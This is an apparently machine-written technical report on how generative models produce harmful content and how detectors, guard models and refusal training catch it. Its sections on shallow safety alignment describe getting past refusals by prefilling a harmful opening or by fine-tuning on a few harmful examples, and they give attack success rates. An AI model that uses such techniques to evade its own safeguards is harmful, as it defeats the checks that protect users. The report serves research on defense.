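# Harmful-content detection in the design of generative AI models

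## How generators work and where a check can be placed

Harmful-content detection in generative AI automatically identifies material that an AI system should not produce or should not show to its user. These systems write text or make images, video or sound on request. Each has at its core a *generator*, a neural network that developers have trained on a very large collection of existing material to produce more of the same kind. A *detector* is any component that scores the harmfulness of a prompt, an internal state of the generator or an output. Some detectors are small classifiers. Others, called *guard models*, are themselves language models. How the generator produces its output determines where developers can place a detector and what information it can use there.

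### Text, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens of a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The loop ends when a special stop token comes up. Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps:

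$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, to make this product as large as possible for the texts in the training collection. No complete answer exists anywhere in the machine until the network has produced the last token, so a check on the whole answer has to wait until then, and any earlier check can use only part of the answer.

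Inside the network, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers mix information between positions by self-attention. For each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the other token's value flows into the first:

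$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{T}/\sqrt{D}\right),\qquad Z=AV$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, $D$ is the length of a query or key, and softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a language model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A small network then transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's vector at the last position.

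The vectors that the layers output are the model's *activations*. They exist only while the model is running and change with every prompt, while the weights normally stay the same between requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download, the activation for one token at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a small classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the final-layer activation for the last token of each prompt.

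### Images, from noise

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take an image and mix random noise into it over many steps, until hardly anything of the picture remains. After $t$ steps the noisy image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and an encoded caption $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the real noise. Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner image, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

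Denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, so latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion work on a compressed version of the image called the latent. *What the DAAM* (2022) divides such a generator into three components: a language model that turns the prompt into word embeddings (vectors that represent the words), a denoising network, and an autoencoder whose decoder turns the final latent into a visible image. The paper studies Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 5 billion image-caption pairs.

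The prompt steers the denoising through cross-attention, which uses the same arithmetic as self-attention except that the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), designers put cross-attention layers at regular intervals throughout the denoiser, so the text embedding acts on the image at several depths within every denoising step. A detector built for ordinary photographs is of little use on the early latents, which are mostly noise. Designers must either run it on the decoder's output or build a different detector for the intermediate stages.

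### Two meanings of "architecture"

Detection "in the architecture" of a model can mean detection in the *network architecture* or in the *system architecture*. The network architecture consists of the generator's layers, the connections between them, and the operation each layer performs. The system architecture is the arrangement of everything in the product, including the user interface, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, any databases, and the filters.

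*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and proposes definitions along this line. It defines a model as trained parameters and the computational specification needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. The paper treats output filters and guardrails as parts of the system, but allows that a filter with its own trained parameters may count as part of a model. A guard model, for instance, is a neural network with its own architecture, even though it is outside the generator.

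Most working detectors belong to the system architecture. Khatri and colleagues state that most production systems rely on separate guard models for inputs and outputs, though they give no count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, similarly reports that developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models together with input filters, output filters and other monitors. It also reports that methods for interpreting a model's internals were little used in production by early 2026.

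An engineer can add or replace a filter without touching the generator, whereas changing the network or its weights requires another round of training. But filters are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weights model and runs it on their own machine gets the generator without the developer's filters.

### Following one request

*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) divides the available safeguards into training-data mitigations, in-model controls, and input and output filters. It describes in-model controls as techniques that alter a model's "architecture", which can mislead, because its main example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, changes the network's weights but not its layout. In this method, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights towards the answers they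 prefer.

The earliest place for a check is the **training data**, months before a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The developer can run a detector over the data and remove documents about explosives, so that the generator never learns from them. With billions of items, nobody can do this by hand, and whatever the detector misses stays in. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that such filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

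The developer can also train the generator to decline requests of this kind. This in-model control uses no separate detector at the time of the request, because the trained weights themselves make a refusal the likely output.

An input filter can score the prompt when the request arrives. If the score is too high, the system blocks the prompt before the generator runs. Because there is no answer to examine yet, the filter has little evidence for detecting harmful content that arises by accident from a neutral prompt. Hao and colleagues include such content among the things a safety measure has to cover.

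If the prompt gets through, the generator processes it, and the generator's **activations** become available before the first token of the answer and at every token after it. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It fits awkwardly into the three-way division. It requires access to the inside of the generator, which an ordinary filter does not, but it isn't an in-model control because it doesn't change the generator. In this report, it counts as a component of the system.

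A detector can also score the **partial output** as the model generates it and stop the answer midway, though a user who watches the text appear may already have read the beginning. *Truth Lies Deep* (2026) describes output guardrails in general as real-time monitors of this kind. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues list that reasoning as another place for a monitor.

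The last place to put a check is on the **finished output**. An output filter receives the whole answer, and an *exchange classifier* receives the prompt as well. This delays the response, because the product must hold the answer back until scoring is finished.

Real products use several of these checkpoints in a row. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes using safety classifiers to filter the training data and a language model to check requests against policy before they reach the image generator. A model trained to reason about content policies then examines all input text and images, including any photograph the user wants to edit, and the final image before the user sees it. The card describes no check on activations or partly generated images, so all the detectors it describes for live requests are in the system architecture.

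### Harmful according to whom

These detectors all need a definition of what to look for. In this report, *harmful information* means content that a law or a stated policy forbids the system to produce, so the same content can be harmful in one product and harmless in another.

Operators can reasonably differ on whether to block a cartoon that mocks a religious figure. OpenAI includes religious satire among the categories that the safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5 should protect against, but a company that sells a drawing tool to newspaper cartoonists could reasonably allow it. A detector that performs perfectly under OpenAI's policy would then make an error every time it blocked such a cartoon in the newspaper tool. For some material, the operator has no such choice because the law forbids it in any product. Sexual images of children are the clearest case.

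### Thresholds and errors

A detector usually outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, but the product needs a yes or a no. The *threshold* is the score above which the detector flags an item. Hao and colleagues show why a round number is a poor choice. They generated 40,904 images, many from prompts meant to cause trouble, and scored each for sexually explicit content. The cut-off for the top 5 percent was only about 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged at most a fraction of those images. The researchers link the low scores to the removal of explicit pictures from the training set, and add that the right threshold depends on the use and the audience.

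Any threshold lets some harmful items through and flags some harmless ones. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put an input filter called Jev in front of a small language model and sent it 970 test prompts, 720 labeled harmful and 250 labeled safe.

| | Refused or not answered | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 703 | 17 | 720 |
| Safe prompts | 27 | 223 | 250 |

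Four standard measures follow from the table, if every refusal counts as a flag:

- The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items that the detector misses: 17 of 720, or 2.4 percent.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful items that it catches, which is one minus the false negative rate: 703 of 720, or 97.6 percent.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags: 27 of 250, or 10.8 percent.
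- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 703 of 730, or 96.3 percent.

The table shows results for the whole pipeline, not the filter alone. With Jev switched off, the language model still left 193 of the harmful prompts and 3 of the safe ones unanswered. The safe prompts are also harder than everyday traffic because they come from XSTest, a benchmark whose safe questions superficially resemble dangerous ones. The false positive rate of 10.8 percent on these prompts may therefore not hold for ordinary users.

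Raising a detector's threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Unlike the other three measures, precision also depends on how common harmful items are. They made up 74 percent of the prompts in this test. Where they are rare, the same two error rates give a much lower precision. This strongly affects how designers combine detectors and what the combination costs.

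## Why a generator without a detector produces harmful content

A generator produces harmful content because its training data contains such content and it is trained to imitate that data. The standard design has no detector to check the output, but this explains only why the harmful content goes uncaught.

### From the training data to the output

Developers collect most training data from the web, and some of it is harmful. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) summarizes earlier audits of LAION-5B, a collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models. Auditors found hateful content, misogynistic stereotypes and instances of child sexual abuse. Cleaned versions came out later, but developers had already trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an earlier version, and cleaning a dataset does not change the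 weights of existing models. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) warns that language models trained on large web collections may also produce harmful content "in the absence of moderation", but it does not measure this risk.

The training objective is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a language model it is the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a training text:

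$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a training document contains a racist joke, and the model gives one of the joke's tokens a probability of 1 percent. That token adds 4.6 to the loss. If an update raises the probability to 50 percent, the token adds only 0.7. The loss is calculated the same way for a token in a harmless text, such as a cake recipe. As long as the data contains racist jokes, a model that avoids them has a higher loss than one that reproduces them.

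For a diffusion model the objective is the denoising loss, the average squared error of the noise estimate:

$$L_{\text{image}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

The training loss is an average over the training images, their captions, the diffusion steps and the noise, and a photograph of a wound counts in the same way as a photograph of a teapot.

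Neither formula has a term for harm. To add one, a developer would need a detector, which is a function that assigns a harm score to a text or an image.

The generation process does not itself check for harmful content. Sampling settings control how often a text generator picks unlikely tokens, regardless of what the tokens mean together, and an image generator's denoising loop has no step that checks the picture.

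### Whether the missing detector is the cause

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report figures that help test the claim. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and chat versions of two open-weights language models. The base versions had been trained only to predict the next token, while the developers had trained the chat versions further, partly to make them refuse such instructions. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

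| Model | Harmful answers, base version | Harmful answers, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 2.1% |

None of the four had a separate detector, so the difference must come from the weights. A smaller comparison by Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggests the same. They tried five language models of similar size to find one that would write harmful image prompts. Mistral-Nemo's text averaged 63 out of 100 on an automatic toxicity classifier, while Phi-4's scored 0.1, which the researchers attribute to frequent refusals.

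The training data and objective therefore make a generator capable of producing harmful content, and without a detector, nothing stops that content from reaching the user. A perfect output filter on the base version of Llama-2 would block every harmful answer, but the model could still generate them. A missing gore filter would matter very little if the generator had never learned to draw gore.

Mitra and colleagues point out that the operator of a search engine typically logs all queries and can later use them to find gaps in its moderation. A developer who releases a model's weights has no such record, because other people run the model on their own machines.

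### Refusal training as a partial substitute

If a chatbot declines a question about building a bomb and answers one about the history of fireworks, something in its network distinguishes the two. In this sense, *refusal training*, which teaches a generator to decline harmful requests, gives it a rudimentary detector. But this detector only changes the probabilities of the next tokens, and doesn't output a score that other software could compare with a threshold.

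In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the generator's answers during training. A kind of detector is therefore present while the weights change, and it is gone when the product runs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives a formula for the idealized result:

$$p_{\text{new}}(a)=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b}p_{\text{old}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

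For a given prompt, $p_{\text{old}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(a)$ are the probabilities of answer $a$ before and after this training. The reward for the answer is $r(a)$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behavior. The sum over all possible answers $b$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, a harmful one at 70 percent and a refusal at 30 percent. If the refusal earns 5 points more and $\beta$ is 1, the harmful answer drops to about 1.5 percent. A larger reward gap would lower it further, but an exponential is never zero, so every answer that was possible before training remains possible.

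*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) concludes that safety training suppresses the harmful capability without removing it. The argument relies partly on an analogy between safety training and studies of reasoning, which found that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases. When they made the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma start with "I apologize, but I cannot" and continue from there, harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. The base versions had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start like this rarely go on to give instructions. Training can therefore reach a nearly perfect score on direct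 requests by making a few opening words more likely.

The researchers call this *shallow safety alignment*, and they found signs of it in both chat models. They compared the chat and base versions token by token along harmful answers, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which $x$ is the request, $h$ the harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token:

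$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)=0\times 1=0$$

The model never starts the harmful answer by itself. But if anything puts the first token in place, the rest follows with certainty.

The effect was less stark in real models. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 percent of cases. Further training can also undo the refusals. Six updates on 100 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks on the same model from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. Even training Llama on harmless data, to summarize conversations, raised the rate to 23.4 percent, although the same training hardly changed Gemma's chat version.

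Training concentrates on the opening of a response even though the examples contain whole refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the examples are too natural. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through, so the model is never trained to recover from a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Under the next-token loss, the pressure to raise the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. After "I apologize, but I", the base model can predict much of the remaining refusal, so those tokens contribute little to the update. The proof assumes that $p$ gets arbitrarily close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, measured $p$ rose sharply after the first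 positions but stayed well below 1, and the researchers claim only a softer version of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to weak training signals at later positions.

One remedy is to train the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When Qi and colleagues did this with 256 examples, the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer fell below 5 percent, but automatically optimized attack strings still worked in 18 to 19 percent of cases.

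In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) later tested much longer openings and found that the deeper training had only moved the point of failure further into the answer. Newer models, including OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had the same weakness. In the open models, though, the researchers could still use the model's activations to tell harmful continuations from harmless ones at points where the model had stopped refusing.

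*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but cites the 2024 study for this claim. Its method trains the model to assess the request before replying. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings and does not show that safety is merely a filter attached to an otherwise unchanged network.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so the decision to refuse no longer has to come at the first token. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models generate several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, and then several answers from each chain. Fixing the chain made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse, so the reasoning influences that decision.

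For the prompts whose outcome depended most on the chain of thought, the decision to comply or refuse formed gradually in gpt-oss-20b. In a small model trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the chain often determined the decision. For one request about identity theft, one opening sentence led to refusal in all 15 runs, while another with nearly the same meaning led to almost complete compliance.

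### Where the decision forms inside the network

If a network can distinguish harmful requests, it should be possible to find the parts that make this distinction. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, April 2026) looks for them in six small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The text lists four base and two instruction-tuned models, but the figures name a slightly different set.

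They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differed in a few words, for example by asking for a tutorial on making a book instead of a bomb. After running both prompts, they ran the harmful one again and overwrote the activations of one component with those from the harmless run. Then they calculated the component's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE}(M)=\lVert P_{hf}-P_{hl}\rVert-\lVert P^{*}_{hf}(M)-P_{hl}\rVert$$

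$P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the next-token probabilities after the harmful and the harmless prompt. $P^{*}_{hf}(M)$ is the next-token probabilities after the harmful prompt with component $M$ overwritten, and the bars denote the sum of absolute differences over the vocabulary. A positive value means the replacement moved the model towards its behavior on the harmless prompt.

The effects were near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last one. Most of the positive effect came from the late MLP blocks, the small networks that transform each token's vector separately. It reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The effects of the attention blocks were mostly near zero, but strongly negative in the first layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers register how harmful the prompt is, that late MLP blocks turn this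 into a signal, and that a few neurons in the last layer act as a gate between answering and refusing.

The data supports the claim about late layers better than the claim about neurons. The neuron effects were around 0.0001, without a statistically significant peak in the late layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that only a few neurons matter, but an effect spread thinly over thousands of neurons would produce the same result.

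The layer results are also puzzling. Each transformer layer works on the previous layer's output, so replacing that output for every token should reproduce the harmless run exactly and give a large positive effect at any depth. Values near or below zero suggest that the replacement covered less than the description implies.

The measure also covers only the next token and cannot separate harmfulness from topic. In the bomb and book example, the most likely token changed from "calor" to "shelter" at two late layers, and neither word is recognizable as an answer or a refusal. When the researchers used their findings to push activations in three late layers towards the harmless side, the model's defense improved by only about 4 percent.

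Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, blame attention instead. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations of reasoning models. In the poorly aligned models, the probe's score stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling about 3 percent of the attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't agree on where to make a repair.

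### Five image generators with their filters off

In October 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested what five open image generators produce with all external filters switched off. The models were Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, and two community variants, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, which their distributors advertise as able to make sexual images. The researchers used a language model to rewrite captions of real news photographs into prompts for five kinds of harmful content, and used the original captions as a control.

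Eight people rated a sample of 1,500 images, 250 for each kind of prompt and 250 for the control. Each image received at least four ratings, on a four-point scale from no harm through mild and moderate to extreme harm. The headline figures count even mild harm as harmful, which considerably affects the figure for hate speech.

| Prompts written for | Harmful, including mild | Moderate or extreme only | Lowest and highest model |
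|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | 74% and 98% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% | 38.4% | 32% and 66% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% | 27.6% | 28% and 70% |
| Stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | 34% and 66% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | 4% and 60% |

The rate for self-harm looks lower than it is, because 71.9 percent of the images from those prompts contained violence. With the original captions, more than 96 percent of the images were safe in every category. The filters were off for these images too, so a generator without a detector does not produce harmful images at a high rate unless the prompt draws on what the model has learned.

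The harmful images were usually less convincing as photographs than the safe ones. FLUX.1-dev produced the most realistic harmful images. Raters found 30.9 percent of them clearly realistic, compared with 63.3 percent of its safe images. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, raters found 1.7 percent of the harmful images clearly realistic.

The researchers then ran three automated moderation tools on the rated images at a threshold of 0.5. Each cell gives recall, then precision.

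| Content | OpenAI Moderation API | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

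Some of these failures come from the threshold. OpenAI's tool caught only 14.9 percent of the self-harm images, but it scored a randomly chosen harmful image above a randomly chosen harmless one about 95 percent of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, all three tools scored the harmful image higher only 46 to 49 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, so moving the threshold wouldn't help. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma, because they have no category for stereotypes or hate speech and the researchers had to use the highest score from any other category. The raters also agreed less on these two kinds of content.

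Low recall can distort comparisons between generators. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that the community variants are especially prone to sexual content, and OpenAI's tool flags those variants most often. It flagged 45.8 percent of the images that AbsoluteReality, one of the variants, produced from sexual prompts, compared with 10.4 percent of FLUX.1-dev's. Human raters found the reverse, with 54 percent for AbsoluteReality and 66 percent for FLUX.1-dev. The human figures cover only 50 images per model, but the gap suggests the tool misses far more harmful images from some generators than from others.

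The prompts were written to be harmful, so the study measures how often a deliberate attempt succeeds, not how often ordinary users encounter such images. The researchers did not repeat the test with the external filters switched on, so the results don't show how many of these images the filters would have stopped. All eight raters were of Greek cultural background and all prompts were in English, which matters most for hate speech and stereotypes.

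### Harm from innocuous prompts

Image generators sometimes add harmful content that a seemingly safe prompt did not explicitly request, which researchers call *harm amplification*. Giakoumoglou and colleagues mention it only briefly, citing earlier work. A caption leaves most of a picture open, and the generator is trained to fill in the rest with whatever tended to accompany similar captions in its training data. If many of the training pictures of women of a certain nationality were sexualized, a request for a plain portrait of such a woman can produce a sexualized image.

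The control images in the same study give a rough idea of the scale. Of the 250 images made from unaltered news captions, raters judged 3.2 percent to contain stereotypes, 2.0 percent hate speech, 0.8 percent sexual content and 0.4 percent violence. Some of the captions may have described such scenes, so amplification probably explains only part of these numbers. When amplification occurs, the prompt contains nothing that would trigger an input filter or cause a generator trained to refuse harmful requests to refuse. A detector has to examine the image, or an intermediate stage of it, to catch the harm.

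## Separate classifiers that read prompts and answers

Operators usually add harmful-content detection to a text generator with a guard model, a second language model. The guard uses only the text of the prompt and the answer, so an operator can use the same guard with any generator to check prompts, answers, or both.

### From two tokens to a decision

Developers format a guard model's input so that the next token the model generates is its verdict. The input contains an instruction, a policy or a question about that policy, and the conversation. They train the model to continue this input with a word such as "yes" or "unsafe".

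Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is a simple example. Its input has three fields. The first describes the setting and how strict to be, the second asks a single yes-or-no question, and the third holds the content. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute the score from just two logits, the raw values that the model assigns to the tokens "yes" and "no" before it converts them into probabilities:

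$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Suppose a user asks how to hurt someone without being caught, the operator's question is whether the content promotes physical violence, and the logits are 2.1 for "yes" and 0.6 for "no". Then $e^{2.1}$ is about 8.17 and $e^{0.6}$ about 1.82, so the score is 8.17 / (8.17 + 1.82), or 0.82. The system flags the message at Mistral's threshold of 0.5, but would let it through if the operator had set the threshold at 0.9.

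The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A threshold of 0.5 means taking whichever word is more likely, while a threshold of 0.9 requires the logit for "yes" to exceed the other by about 2.2. Mistral describes the score as calibrated, which would mean about 80 percent of the items with a score of 0.8 violate the policy. Mistral's published comparisons all use a threshold of 0.5, so they can't confirm this.

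Some guards return only a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and others write out their reasoning first. An operator who gets only a label has no threshold to adjust, but can usually read the token probabilities if they run an open-weights guard on their own machine.

Developers mostly report a guard's performance as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

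When precision and recall differ, the F1 score is closer to the lower one. A guard with a precision of 90.8 percent and a recall of 46.0 percent has an F1 score of 61.1 percent, below the average of the two, 68.4 percent.

### Three ways to supply the policy

The oldest of the main designs uses a fixed list of harm categories, which the developer trains into the guard's weights. Meta's Llama Guard used this design in 2023, and Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard still use it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, lists nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal data, copyright violation and politically sensitive topics. The team trained the guard on 1.19 million examples. It included matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that the guard would not learn to treat "make" as a warning sign.

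A classifier with a fixed list of harm categories applies its developer's policy in every product that uses it. Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures. On a Chinese test set that Qwen3Guard's developers built for such topics, its 8-billion-parameter version scored up to 88.6 percent on prompts, while Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9 percent. The gap probably reflects differences in policy more than in ability to process Chinese, since the same team wrote both the category and the test.

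Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which operators who disagree with its policy can count as either safe or unsafe. To find controversial examples, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model in each pair flagged content more readily than the other. The team then gave the new label to training examples that the two models classified differently.

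The classifier's scores depend heavily on whether the operator counts controversial prompts as safe or unsafe. If they count as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter version scores 91.4 percent on Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, but only 68.9 percent on ToxicChat, whose labels are more permissive. If they count as safe, it scores 76.0 percent on Aegis and 82.8 percent on ToxicChat.

In the second design, the operator writes the policy and supplies it with each piece of content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weights models of this kind, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. They write out their reasoning about how the policy applies and then give a label. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labeled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. With the newer models, a gaming forum could write a rule against posts about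 cheating and revise it whenever players found a new way to cheat.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. An item counted as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The larger model got 46.3 percent of the items right and the smaller one 43.6 percent. The gpt-oss models from which OpenAI developed them scored about 32 percent, and a version that OpenAI uses internally scored 52.2 percent. Accuracy on any single policy must be at least as high as these figures, but OpenAI doesn't say how many policies each item involved, so the difference can't be calculated.

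OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform this kind of reasoning, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. For a narrow policy, far fewer examples may be enough. In its guidance for developers, Google describes a small language model that reached an F1 score of 80 percent on hate speech after training on 200 labeled comments, and 83.7 percent after 800.

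Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of compute, as much as 16 percent of the total in some recent OpenAI launches. OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to select the content that needs reasoning, and sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

Shieldstral is an example of the third design. The operator again sets the policy at run time, but as a yes-or-no question, which the guard answers with a single token. This works only if the guard answers the exact question, not just whether the content seems harmful in general. Calvi and colleagues trained it on 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million came from public text datasets and 4.5 million included images. For the other 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text is paired with a question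 about the first category, where the correct answer is "yes", and with a question about the second, where it is "no".

To test the guard on unfamiliar policies, the researchers wrote a separate list of 52 narrow categories and again generated closely related texts. In one pair, the first text describes a physical attack, the second describes a kidnapping, and the question for both is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. A guard that flags everything harmful gets the second wrong. Shieldstral scored 91.3 percent on this test, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1 percent.

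Much of Shieldstral's result comes from the generated examples. On a validation set of the same kind, a version trained only on public data had 90.8 percent precision and 46.0 percent recall, so it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95.0 percent but lowered precision to 75.9 percent. The researchers then blended the weights of three versions of the model, which raised precision to 92.0 percent and lowered recall to 85.7 percent.

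Some of the test's labels are debatable. Many people would say that a kidnapping involves deliberate physical harm, but the test's answer is "no". Language models both wrote and checked the test texts, so a high score partly means agreement with another model about where the boundaries lie.

On the download page for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral recommends asking about one policy at a time. A product with ten rules would therefore need ten runs per message to find out which rule a message broke. The alternative is to list all the categories in the instruction and ask one broad question, which gives a single score for the whole list.

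### What an average F1 score hides

On public text benchmarks, Calvi and colleagues report the same average F1 score, 84.9 percent, for Shieldstral and the much larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* gives the paper's averages for Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 4 as 84.0 and 69.1 percent. The figures for individual benchmarks, which Mistral published with the model, vary far more:

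| F1 score (%) | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Qwen3Guard-8B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, prompts | 99.4 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 97.9 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 51.0 |
| Aegis v2, answers | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 64.7 |
| XSTest, answers | 93.5 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |
| RTP-LX, prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 43.9 |
| Average over all text benchmarks | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 69.1 |

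The two guards tied for first place have different strengths. Shieldstral leads the other by 12 points on the answers in Aegis v2 and trails it by almost 14 on the multilingual prompts. The average is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them, whether an operator's users mostly speak English or come from all over the world.

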